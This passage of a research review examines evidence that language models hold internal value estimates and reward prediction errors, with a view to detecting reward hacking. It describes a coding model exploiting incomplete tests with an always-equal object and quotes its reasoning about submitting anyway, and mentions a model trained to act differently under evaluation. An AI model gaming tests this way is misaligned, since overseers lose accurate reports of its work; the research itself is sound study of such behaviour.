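The scores had some influence in the expected direction. The model repeated the best attempt 3.0% of the time with true scores, nearly twice the 1.6% with reversed scores. Without scores, the rate was 1.8%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model reads the reward but that the reward has a weak effect.

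This does not contradict the results from Llama. In the two-step game, the points are the only way to learn which choice is better, so a player that ignored them could not beat chance. A programming model has already learned a lot about what a correct program looks like, and an earlier attempt may help mainly by showing the format or suggesting an approach. Kwon and colleagues also didn't examine activations, so the models may have computed prediction errors that barely affected their answers.

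The results limit how far the Llama findings are likely to generalise. Developers worry about reward hacking most often in programming, where rewards in the prompt seem to make little difference. A TD error found in a game about apples and oranges may play no significant part when the same model writes code.

### Rewards in the prompt and rewards in training

In all of these language-model experiments, the reward is part of the text and the weights stay fixed. Standard fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model usually doesn't see its reward as text, so a feature that responds to "You get 5 points" would not respond to the reward.

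Agents that read test results while they work more closely resemble the models in the experiments. But they see those results within a single task, while reward hacking usually develops over thousands of responses to different prompts. A model starts each response without a record of the earlier ones, so any expectation it learned from their rewards must be in its weights. The experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen tested expectations that the models formed from their prompts, so they provide no direct evidence about expectations learned through fine-tuning.

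## Value estimates inside models, and what fine-tuning does to them

After fine-tuning on thousands of graded responses, a model might contain an estimate of how well its current response will score. This estimate would be a value in the sense of V(s).

Several other quantities correlate with value and can be mistaken for it. Confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and correctness is whether the answer is right. A model may also have a general representation of good and bad that responds to any sign of success. A confident wrong answer helps distinguish these quantities, because confidence is high, correctness is low, and value depends on whether the grader notices the error.

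### Predicting success from the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for an estimate of success in models that had read a question but not begun to answer it. They trained linear probes on trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted correctness better than the confidence the models stated in words. The probe scores were closely related to whether a model answered "I don't know", so they seem to reflect confidence as well as accuracy.

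That approach worked less well on mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 for it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe can also predict success without picking up anything specific to the model, because some questions are hard for everyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, using students' results to measure human difficulty. They trained one probe to rank the problems by human difficulty and another by how often the model solved them. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, for two Qwen maths models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at three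 levels of reasoning.

| Information used | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before the answer | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Words in the question | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

The activations contain information that the wording doesn't, but the wording accounts for a large part of the result. The activations also match human difficulty much better than they match the model's own success rate, whereas a value estimate should match the success rate better. Noise explains some of the gap. The success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five attempts per problem, which gives each estimate a standard deviation of 22 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

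The probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty did, so it probably captures something specific to that model. But the comparison favours the probe because its training data included that model's results.

Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning, the share of maths problems it solved by majority vote rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that a model that reasons for longer can recover from a bad start, so success depends more on what happens after the probe's reading. A non-linear probe brought the AUROC back up to 0.76, but the same kind of probe almost completely failed to rank the competition problems by success rate.

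### Using the policy as its own critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method that uses this kind of probe during training. POISE replaces PPO's separate critic with a linear regression on the policy's own activations. The regression uses the average activations over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus three measures of how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote.

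A baseline that depends on the response can spoil the training update. For example, if a probe could tell perfectly from each response whether it was right, every prediction would equal the reward, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. In POISE, the model therefore writes two responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each comes from the activations of the other:

A₁ = r₁ − g(φ₂) and A₂ = r₂ − g(φ₁),

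where φ₁ and φ₂ are the measurements from the two responses and g is the regression. Suppose the first response passes and the second fails, and the regression predicts 0.7 from the first and 0.6 from the second. The advantages are then 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

Unlike GRPO's advantages, these advantages don't have to add up to zero, so their average can show whether rewards are higher or lower than expected. In a run with Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, while the average advantage stayed slightly below zero. The training program updates the regression at every step, and the estimates kept pace with the improvement and were, if anything, a little too high.

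On a set of maths problems, the probe's estimates for Qwen3-4B correlated at 0.870 with the average reward over eight responses, compared with 0.676 for a separately trained critic as large as the policy. The probe's average error was 0.141, compared with 0.262 for the critic. Choi and colleagues made the same comparison for 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower error in 16.

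The critic in this test received only the prompt, whereas the probe also had information from a response, which seems to matter a great deal. In a further test on the same model and type of problem, prompt activations alone gave a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's. Reasoning activations alone gave 0.821, and the model's average uncertainty about its tokens gave 0.780 without any activations. Much of what the probe uses may therefore be the model's ordinary confidence.

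POISE's gain over PPO in training was small. After training on maths alone, Qwen3-4B scored 50.1 with POISE and 49.3 with PPO, whose critic in this case did have access to the response as it developed. After training on six kinds of task, the averages were 58.10 and 57.24. That second lead came from two logic benchmarks, and PPO was slightly ahead on the other 15 taken together. POISE's more practical advantage is that it doesn't require training a second large model.

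POISE estimates value by predicting expected reward under the current policy. But it gives one value for the whole prompt, so it can't produce the step-by-step changes that make up a TD error. Its estimates also follow the proxy reward because the regression learns from whatever score the grader gives. They would do so even if the policy didn't use the information they are based on.

### The value axis

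Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a value estimate without fitting a probe to success rates. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. Each rewrite scores +1 if it satisfies the criterion and −1 if it doesn't, and the player has up to five attempts at each paragraph. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, which let the researchers choose when the player discovered the criterion.

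They then ran Qwen3-8B over these conversations and took the first paragraph after the one in which the player made the discovery. For the dash criterion, they averaged the activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The value axis is the average of this difference across all the conversations. The paragraph receives its +1 only after it ends, so the axis cannot reflect that feedback.

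On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished words after the crucial point from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95, so it is not specific to dashes or any other criterion in the original set. But words late in a paragraph also differ from earlier ones in other ways, and those differences could explain the results on both the original and the new criteria.

Calling this difference "value" is also questionable. By this stage the player has worked out the criterion and stated it, so a good estimate of expected reward should already be high before the dash. The paragraph only meets the requirement once the dash appears, so the axis could represent "this is done" as much as "this is likely to succeed".

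The results on other tasks are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, then asked it whether its answer was correct. The reading along the axis was higher at "yes" than at "no", and the pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. Readings taken just before the reply also separated confident from unconfident cases, with an AUROC above 0.75.

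The axis also tracked changes within a response. Responses containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", which usually mark a change of course, had lower readings on average, and the reading dropped sharply just before the change. Value and confidence should both fall when a line of reasoning starts to fail, so the drop is consistent with either.

The tests on code suggest that the axis does not measure correctness. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct LeetCode solutions and altered them in several ways. Shuffling the lines lowered the readings most, by 1.05 standard deviations. Renaming the variables to single letters, which doesn't stop the code from working, caused the next largest drop, 0.69. Real bugs were harder to distinguish. The axis may respond largely to how well written the code looks, which would not affect the score from a grader that runs tests.

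To test whether the model uses the axis, Jiang and colleagues steered along it. Moving the activations towards high value made Qwen more likely to call a partial solution promising and less likely to change course. It also shortened the model's code and removed comments and type hints, the optional labels that show what kind of data a function expects. Steering the other way made Qwen change course more often and write long, rambling comments.

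So the axis does influence the model's behaviour, and the effect looks like confidence, since someone who is sure of an answer checks and explains it less. A value estimate would also affect whether the model continues, but the experiments don't show that a reading of 0.8, say, corresponds to a higher expected reward than confidence alone would predict.

### Training the model to prefer a word

The clearest evidence that training shifts the axis comes from training models on an arbitrary preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. On average, the models picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% after.

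The researchers then put each word on the list into the model's reply in turn and measured the activation along the value axis at that word. Before training, the preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials, close to chance. After training, it had the highest reading in 36.2%, and 44 of the 50 models showed an increase, even though the DPO loss has no term for activations along this axis.

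The shift is real but far from complete. The models chose their word 88% of the time, but a different word had the highest reading on the axis in almost two-thirds of trials. Inferring the models' preferences from the axis alone would therefore usually give the wrong answer.

The preference also carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word, where the reading rose about 24 times as much as for control words. In ten more models trained to avoid a word, the avoided word had the lowest reading in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

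The preferred words had a stranger effect on unrelated code. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to solve the 225 LeetCode problems, using their preferred word in the names of functions and variables. The models then wrote shorter code with fewer comments and type hints, as they did when steered towards high value. Control words had no such effect, and models told to use a word they had learned to avoid wrote more. Using a preferred word in names apparently made the models act as if they were more confident in their solutions.

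That explanation is based on the resemblance to steering. A direct test would be to hold the reading along the axis at its earlier level while the model used the word, and check whether the code still became terser.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the value axis simply represents how good the word is. When the preferred word appeared in the user's message instead of the model's reply, training hardly changed its reading in ten of the models. It ranked highest in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% afterwards. They also built a second axis from the difference between the paragraph in which the player discovered the criterion and the paragraph after it. Readings along this axis rose in both the user's message and the model's reply, and steering a word in the user's message along it made the model choose that word more often. The second axis therefore seems closer to a general representation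 of what is good, while the value axis concerns the model's own response.

Fine-tuning also shifts the value axis in ways that don't involve preferences. Training Qwen3-8B on worked answers to GSM8K or to a set of science questions raised its readings on correct answers to new questions of the same kind, but not on a different maths benchmark. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence in a domain where the model has improved. But the training also made that style of answer more familiar, and they did not separate the effect of familiarity from that of confidence.

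### Rulers, receipts and functional welfare

DPO never gives the model a numerical reward. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in a maze made of emoji. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a penalty, and receipts were neutral.

After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. The reward vector is the average for rewarded moves minus the average of the other two groups. They calculated the punishment vector the same way for punished moves. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

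That result is less striking than it sounds because the method partly produces it. Two directions have a cosine of −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. If the three averages were equally far from one another, the reward and punishment vectors would have a cosine of −0.5. Han and colleagues therefore also measured both vectors from the neutral group alone, where equally spaced averages would give +0.5. The vectors were still opposed, so reward and punishment seem to lie at opposite ends of one axis.

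Outside the maze, the punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it lined up with negative emotion concepts. Steering along it made the models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse harmless requests and keep changing course. The reward vector did the opposite. The effects were the same when the researchers swapped the rewarded and penalized emojis, so they did not depend on which emoji was rewarded.

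Han and colleagues call this a "functional welfare axis", meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. They make no claim about whether the model experiences anything.

The vectors also worked in models that had never trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only learned to predict text. The axis therefore existed before the reinforcement learning, but it distinguished good tiles from bad ones only in maze-trained models. A few hundred steps of training were apparently enough to connect an arbitrary picture to the model's existing representation of success and failure.

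David Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, followed this process in more models. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two vectors in the later layers was +0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375. Qwen3-4B reached −0.54, barely more negative than equal spacing would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, the cosine was +0.09. This suggests that a model has to learn the task before its rewards become attached to the axis, but a single unsuccessful Llama run is weak evidence.

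The evidence for tracking correctness is stronger for the functional welfare axis than for the value axis. On maths problems and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, readings along the reward vector were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference remained when Han and colleagues compared answers given with similar confidence, so confidence does not fully explain it.

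The axis also looks much more like a general sense of good and bad. An axis that a model learns from ordinary text, and that lines up with emotions, could come from descriptions of people whose plans succeed or fail. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* separates two things that the axis combines: tracking whether a task is going well, and reacting excessively to failure, such as by refusing harmless requests. It warns that training a model's activations during failure to resemble those during success, in order to fix the excessive reaction, could damage the tracking. Rewarding a hack might accidentally do similar damage, since it treats failure at the real task as success.

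The axis measures value in the strict sense only if it tracks how much reward to expect. In the replication's maze, reaching the goal gave a reward of +20 and each neutral step gave −0.1, so a route with 10 neutral steps had a total reward of 19 and one with 60 had a total of 14. A value estimate at the start should be higher for a model that will take the shorter route, but a simple signal that things are going well might be the same for both. When a reader asked whether the axis tracked a trajectory's total reward, Han said he didn't know but expected it to separate high-reward trajectories from low-reward ones.

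### Which reward the estimates follow

The favourite words and the emoji had no merit except what training gave them, yet the readings rose for them. This shows that a model's internal estimate of success can shift towards whatever training favours, so the readings would probably shift towards a proxy reward too. But these experiments had no separate intended reward to conflict with the proxy, so the model never had to represent a response as both rewarded and wrong.

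It is also unclear whether reward causes the changes in the readings. The effects in the maze largely remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples. The value axis also shifted after DPO and after training on worked answers. Both axes may partly reflect how closely a response matches what the model has learned to produce. If so, they would still tend to follow the proxy, because it determines which responses training makes more likely, but their readings would not be predictions of reward.

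One experiment in *The Value Axis* comes closer to separating the grader from the task. It used a 49-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation, and to add type hints to its code when under evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for the original model, then compared readings on coding questions that mentioned Wood Labs with readings on coding questions that came with signs of ordinary use. The trained model's readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the prompt mentioned Wood Labs, while the original model's readings hardly differed.

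The model may have learned to associate evaluation with reward, in which case the axis would be responding to the presence of a grader. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that evaluation gave the model a clearer goal, because it had learned exactly what to do when evaluated. Testing a version of the model trained to add type hints only in ordinary use would help distinguish between these explanations.

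Readings for ordinary chat prompts are similarly ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues measured the value axis for 57,432 user prompts just before the model began to reply. Requests to extract information from a text had some of the highest readings, and politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, had some of the lowest. Qwen can easily write an answer to that question, so the low reading may reflect what its training penalised more than what it can do. The version of Qwen without this later training showed no such pattern, but the researchers used the trained model's axis for both versions, and the earlier one may represent the same thing in a different direction.

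These influences would conflict in a coding model that had learned to tamper with its tests. Training would have taught the model to associate tampering with success, while whatever it still knew about correct programs would push its value estimates down, so the estimates read from the model during tampering could be high or low.

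## Step-by-step prediction errors in reasoning models

A value estimate measures how promising a response looks at one moment, and a TD error measures how much one step changes that estimate. Xu and colleagues looked for TD errors in models that write out long solutions to maths problems. The prompts contain no record of past rewards, so any expectation of success has to come from what the model learned before it saw the problem. This setup is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the games of apples and oranges, and Xu and colleagues make the most direct claim so far that a language model has its own reward prediction error.

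The paper reports "value neurons", which represent how likely the model is to succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which represent the prediction error. A neuron here is one coordinate of the residual stream at one layer, and it is given one of these labels when a probe relies on it heavily. Xu and colleagues write that the terms are analogies and do not establish a biological correspondence. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, supported the dopamine neurons mainly with case studies. The latest version adds a probe, a correlation and a practical test.

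### Measuring the error paragraph by paragraph

The researchers first estimate the true TD errors. At each paragraph break, they sample completions and use the share that are correct as the estimated value. A paragraph's TD error is the change in this value from the break before it to the break after it.

For example, suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47. The success rates below are invented and assume 20 finishes sampled at each break.

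| Paragraph | What the model writes | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the problem | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | Finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Adds them to get 53, counting some numbers twice | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Notices the overlap and subtracts 6 | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| 5 | Gives 47 as the answer | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 |

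In the last row, the value after the paragraph stands for the reward of 1.

Xu and colleagues then train a probe to predict these errors from the activations at one layer. They standardize each coordinate of the activations over the whole response, then average it over the tokens of each paragraph. After training, they remove the coordinates with the smallest probe weights until fewer than 1% remain. Each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, one of their main models, has 3,584 coordinates, so 1% is about 36. They report that the remaining coordinates still carry information about the TD error.

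Both training and scoring use only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. In the example, that leaves paragraphs 3 and 4. The filter is useful because small measured changes are mostly noise. With 20 finishes and a true success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 16 points.

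But by removing quiet paragraphs, the filter also prevents one of the most basic tests of a prediction error, which is whether it stays near zero during a long, uneventful calculation. Sampling more finishes would solve this but take more compute. With 400 at each break, the noise in the difference would fall to about 3.5 points, and the researchers could score the quiet paragraphs too.

The rescaling creates a less obvious problem, which is that a coordinate representing only the current value can match the signs of the true errors. In the example, the values after the five paragraphs average 0.68. If the paragraphs are equally long, subtracting this average leaves −0.48 for paragraph 3 and +0.27 for paragraph 4, while the true errors are −0.45 and +0.75. The signs match for both paragraphs, and these are the only two that pass the filter.

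### How strong the correlation is

The appendix gives rank correlations between the probe's predictions and the measured errors for a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The correlations are averages over every layer and three random seeds.

The mean correlation was 0.281 when the researchers included only changes larger than 0.3. It was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2, and 0.193 with 0.4.

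Even the best of these figures is weak. Some layers must do better than the average, and noise in the measured errors lowers all the figures, so the activations may contain more information than 0.281 suggests. The result does show some relationship, but it may be with something simpler than the size of the error.

A detector that only sorted paragraphs into good and bad could match or exceed the rank correlation of 0.281. If half the large changes are positive and half negative, a detector that always identified the sign but gave no information about size would have a rank correlation of 0.87. One that identified the sign correctly only 66% of the time would reach 0.281.

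The filter also makes value harder to tell apart from error. If the values before and after a paragraph are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value after the paragraph has a correlation of 0.71 with the change. Among changes larger than 0.3 in either direction, the correlation rises to 0.89, because a large rise usually ends at a high value and a large fall at a low one. Real values are not independent from one paragraph to the next, but the filter should have a similar effect on them.

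Xu and colleagues measured the value at both ends of each paragraph, so they could distinguish these possibilities by entering the two values separately in a regression and checking whether the earlier one has a negative weight.

### One neuron in two solutions

The case studies follow coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one attempt, a value probe initially predicted a low chance of success, but the model eventually solved the problem. The coordinate's activation rose sharply around the 300th token, when the model reached a key conclusion, fell back as the reasoning continued steadily, and rose again near the final answer. In another attempt, the probe initially predicted a high chance of success, but the model made a mistake between the 400th and 600th tokens and failed. The activation dropped during the mistake.

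The same coordinate behaved similarly on Minerva Math, a different set of problems. It had a peak around the 200th token of one solution and a trough between the 300th and 400th tokens of another. It was among the top 50 coordinates in its layer on both sets, so the result is not specific to one set.

The activation rose and then fell at the key conclusion. This counts against a signal that simply tracks value, because such a signal should have stayed high afterward. The activation is also hard to explain as surprisal, because a lucky insight and an unexpected mistake can both be improbable, yet it moved in opposite directions for the two.

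The second peak fits less well. According to the paper, the steps after the key conclusion were predictable and had low TD error. If the model was by then very likely to finish correctly, writing the answer should have barely changed its chance of success, as in paragraph 5 of the example. The peak makes more sense if the coordinate responds to important steps, such as the final answer.

Models seem to represent how important a reasoning step is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained a small probe to predict from a step's activations whether the step could be removed. The probe was right at least 80% of the time and did better than methods that used the step without its context. It had access only to the step and the text before it, so this information was present before the model wrote the rest of the solution.

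Importance could also explain the troughs, if a mistaken paragraph counts as one the solution could do without. Researchers could check this by comparing mistakes that ruin the solution with mistakes in side calculations that the final answer does not use. The solution could do without either kind, but only the first should produce a large negative prediction error.

Selection is also a problem. The researchers chose the coordinates because they rose in cases of unexpected success and fell in cases of unexpected failure, then illustrated them with cases of the same kind. Every trace has a highest and a lowest point, and a reader who knows where the mistake is can easily match it to a nearby dip. A fairer test would fix the coordinate in advance, have people or a program mark the turning points in hundreds of new solutions without seeing the activations, and measure how often the peaks and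 troughs coincide with the marks.

### Letting the probe choose the next step

The most practical result comes from guided search, in which the model proposes several possible next steps and the probe's score is used to choose which one to keep. On MATH500, this gave an average accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best competing method and 66.1% for choosing a step at random.

A probe that Xu and colleagues trained on MATH500 using Llama-3.1-8B also improved the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, which has easier problems. Accuracy was 94.4% with the probe, compared with 92.8% for an existing method of scoring reasoning steps and 90.7% for random choice. So the probe picks up something useful that carries over to new problems, which is more than one would expect from the modest correlation.

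But guided search can't show whether a probe measures TD error or value. Suppose the model currently has a 40% chance of success, and three candidate steps would change it to 30%, 50% or 80%. The TD errors are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.4, and the third step is best by either measure. All the candidates start from the same text, so subtracting the current value takes 0.4 off each and never changes their order. The search would work equally well if the probe ignored the earlier expectation. A probe that detected good mathematical steps would also do well.

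This objection matters for the claim about prediction errors, because the paper's strongest practical evidence does not depend on the subtraction that defines a prediction error. Someone who wants a better maths solver can mostly ignore it.

### What happens without the value neurons

The first evidence for value neurons comes from the value probe, which predicts from the end of the question whether the model will succeed. When Xu and colleagues removed more than 99% of the probe's inputs, its accuracy hardly fell and sometimes rose slightly. They found the same pattern in Llama, Gemma and Phi models. On Minerva Math, a reading taken after the model had written its whole solution separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC mostly above 0.8.

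The prediction is much weaker before the response begins. A value probe trained on MATH500 had an AUROC of 0.692 on GSM8K, compared with 0.661 for question length alone and 0.641 for the question-only method of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Much of what the probe has learned may therefore be that long questions tend to be hard.

The ablations had much larger effects. The researchers set 1% of the coordinates to zero in a single layer of the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500.

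| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but it is less clear whether it uses them to estimate its chances of success. A model that lost only that estimate might give up on good approaches or persist with bad ones, which would lower its accuracy. But it should still be able to do arithmetic, and an accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the whole computation broke down.

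One possible cause is that the value neurons include some of the residual stream's unusually large coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus point out that the mathematical theory of transformers does not predict these outliers. A random 1% of coordinates will usually miss most of them, so random removal is a weak control.

The latest version therefore adds four controls based on known oddities of transformers, such as a few enormous activations, single weights with outsized influence, and "rogue dimensions" that dominate comparisons between activation vectors. Of these controls, removing the rogue dimensions lowered accuracy on MATH500 the most, from 75.2% to 65.8%. Accuracy stayed at or above 73.2% with the other three. Removing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%.

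These controls make the simplest version of the objection unlikely, but the researchers ran them only in layer 2, where removing the value neurons had the smallest effect of the four layers. The controls are more important in layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%. The known oddities may also involve far fewer coordinates than the 1% removed as value neurons. The best control would remove the same number of coordinates as value neurons in every layer, choosing ones with the same typical size but little weight in the value probe.

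Such a control can change the conclusion. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied features that distinguished a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on maths from the original model. They found these features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from two models' activations together. The features reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random seeds. But over 100 paired comparisons, removing the features did no detectable task-specific harm beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude. The result shows that a feature can be reproducible and still fail this test, but it doesn't refute the findings on value neurons, which are different features found by a different method.

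Xu and colleagues also test factual recall as a control, to see whether removing the value neurons harms abilities other than reasoning. The difference in answer length complicates this comparison. Suppose the ablation gives each token a 1 in 200 chance of containing a fatal error. A five-token factual answer would avoid such an error 97.5% of the time, but a 500-token solution would avoid one only 8% of the time. Factual recall could therefore look almost intact even if the damage had nothing to do with reasoning or value. A better control would be a task with long answers and no uncertainty about success, such as copying out a page of text.

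In a further ablation, zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517, while zeroing a random 20% changed its trace very little. This shift would be expected if the error signal is calculated from the value signal. It would also be expected after any severe disturbance, and removing just 1% of the value neurons from one layer of the smaller model was already severe. A more specific test would steer the value estimate upwards at a single paragraph break, without zeroing any neurons. If coordinate 1517 represents outcome minus expectation, its activation in the next paragraph should fall by a predictable amount.

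The paper leaves large activations for future work, along with whether the probes are stable when researchers sample new responses. It also thanks Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication. The acknowledgement credits her work with improving the team's understanding of the results but doesn't specify which results she reproduced, so it isn't evidence for or against the findings about the neurons.

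### Same step, different expectation

The most important experiment missing from the paper would hold the outcome of a reasoning step fixed and vary the expectation, as the experiments on monkeys did with juice.

Testing the effect of a hint would be fairly easy. In the counting problem, the researchers could add a hint to the prompt, such as a reminder that some numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5, and then run the model over the same five paragraphs without letting it write new ones. After the mistake in paragraph 3, a model with the hint would probably correct itself, so its chance of success might be 0.90 instead of 0.20.

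| Paragraph 4 | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| With the hint | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The paragraph's wording and the value after it are the same with or without the hint, so a detector of good steps or a value signal should respond about equally in both cases. A prediction error should almost disappear when the hint is given. An irrelevant hint of the same length would show whether the extra text alone changes the activations.

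Researchers would also need to test bad steps this way. With the hint, the mistake in paragraph 3 might lower the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.90, an error of −0.05 instead of −0.45. A prediction error should shrink towards zero for both good and bad steps, while a detector of good and bad mathematics would still distinguish the two paragraphs clearly. A signal for how much a step matters would also fit this pattern, so it helps to include cases where the hint changes the expectation in the other direction, such as a misleading hint that makes a correct step more surprising.

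It is also unclear whether the signal reflects the model's own expectation or its measured success rate. In the latest version, the probe learns from success rates that the researchers obtained by sampling, but a model can be wrong about its own chances. A monkey's dopamine response depends on what the monkey expects, even if the experimenter has changed the odds. A similar test for models would use problems where the value neurons indicate a high chance of success but sampling shows a low one. When a solution to one of these problems starts to fail, an error based on the model's own estimate should be strongly negative, while the sampled success rate might barely change.

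None of this rules out a real TD error. The traces have roughly the right shape, and such a signal could plausibly help determine whether a model should backtrack. But the tests don't support a name as strong as "dopamine neurons", and "coordinates that help distinguish good steps from bad ones" would be a safer description for now.

### When success means a correct answer

The main experiments use maths problems, where success means a correct final answer. Because the grader rewards only correct answers, estimates of correctness and reward should be almost the same in these experiments. The results therefore can't show whether the coordinates would track correctness or reward if a model learned to earn the reward with a wrong answer.

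One result suggests that some of the signal about success is present before a model receives any reward for correct answers. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning, and on two models that different teams had fine-tuned from it. When 1% of coordinates were counted as value neurons, the original model shared about 44% of them with one tuned model and 45% with the other, whereas random sets would share about 1%.

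The overlap in coordinates is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's structure in place. If the probes tend to use coordinates with unusual scales, they will use many of the same ones in all three models, whatever those coordinates represent. Comparing the probes' outputs on the same solutions would be more informative than comparing which coordinates they use.

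Researchers could test whether the signal tracks passing the faulty tests or solving the task correctly by studying a coding model that is learning to exploit those tests. At each paragraph break in the model's reasoning, they would calculate two success rates from the same sampled completions, one using the faulty tests and one using reliable tests. They could then check which rate's changes from one break to the next match the readings of a probe trained earlier on honest solutions.

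The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that differences between a model's internal value estimates and its visible behaviour might help with monitoring, particularly for models that behave differently under evaluation. It also warns that the probes may need refreshing when the policy changes substantially, as it does during reinforcement learning. Refreshing them would require new labels, and if those came from the faulty tests, the probes would learn to treat a successful exploit as progress.

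## Would a reward hack leave a distinctive prediction error?

Detecting a reward hack from prediction errors in a model's activations depends on four premises, and any of them could fail:

- The model predicts its reward.
- Its activations register departures from that prediction.
- Reward hacks cause departures that honest successes do not.
- The departures last long enough for someone to read them.

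No paper seems to argue for or against all four together, and nobody appears to have tested them in a model while it was learning to hack. The argument therefore has to rely heavily on definitions and invented numbers, and most of its conclusions are inferences.

### Predicting what the grader will accept

Most of the evidence that models internally estimate their success comes from maths problems, where satisfying the grader and being right are the same thing. To predict the reward for a hack, a model has to estimate what a faulty grader will accept.

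Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found signs of such an expectation. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests that three kinds of trick could pass. One trick was to return an object whose equality check always returns true, so it matches any expected output. In an example from step 140 of training, the model's reasoning includes a statement that this object does not solve the problem, followed by "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

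So a model can predict the proxy reward separately from correctness. The evidence that it does this for every response is weaker, because much of the data came from asking the model about finished solutions, and a question can bring out knowledge that the model didn't use while writing.

Some hacks may involve no prediction of reward. Training could simply make a habit more likely, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. If the model does not predict the reward, its activations cannot contain a reward prediction error.

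### Where the surprise would occur

In standard fine-tuning, the model never receives its score, so its activations could reveal a reward hack only if writing the hack changed the model's own estimate of success.

Suppose honest attempts solve a hard problem 10% of the time, while an exploit always earns a reward of 1. The table traces a response that uses the exploit. It assumes that the model's value estimates follow the proxy reward and become accurate with training.

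| Stage of training | Value at the start | Change when the model writes the exploit | Error when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit works for the first time | 0.10 | 0 | +0.90 |
| The model uses it in half of its responses | 0.55 | +0.45 | 0 |
| The model uses it every time | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

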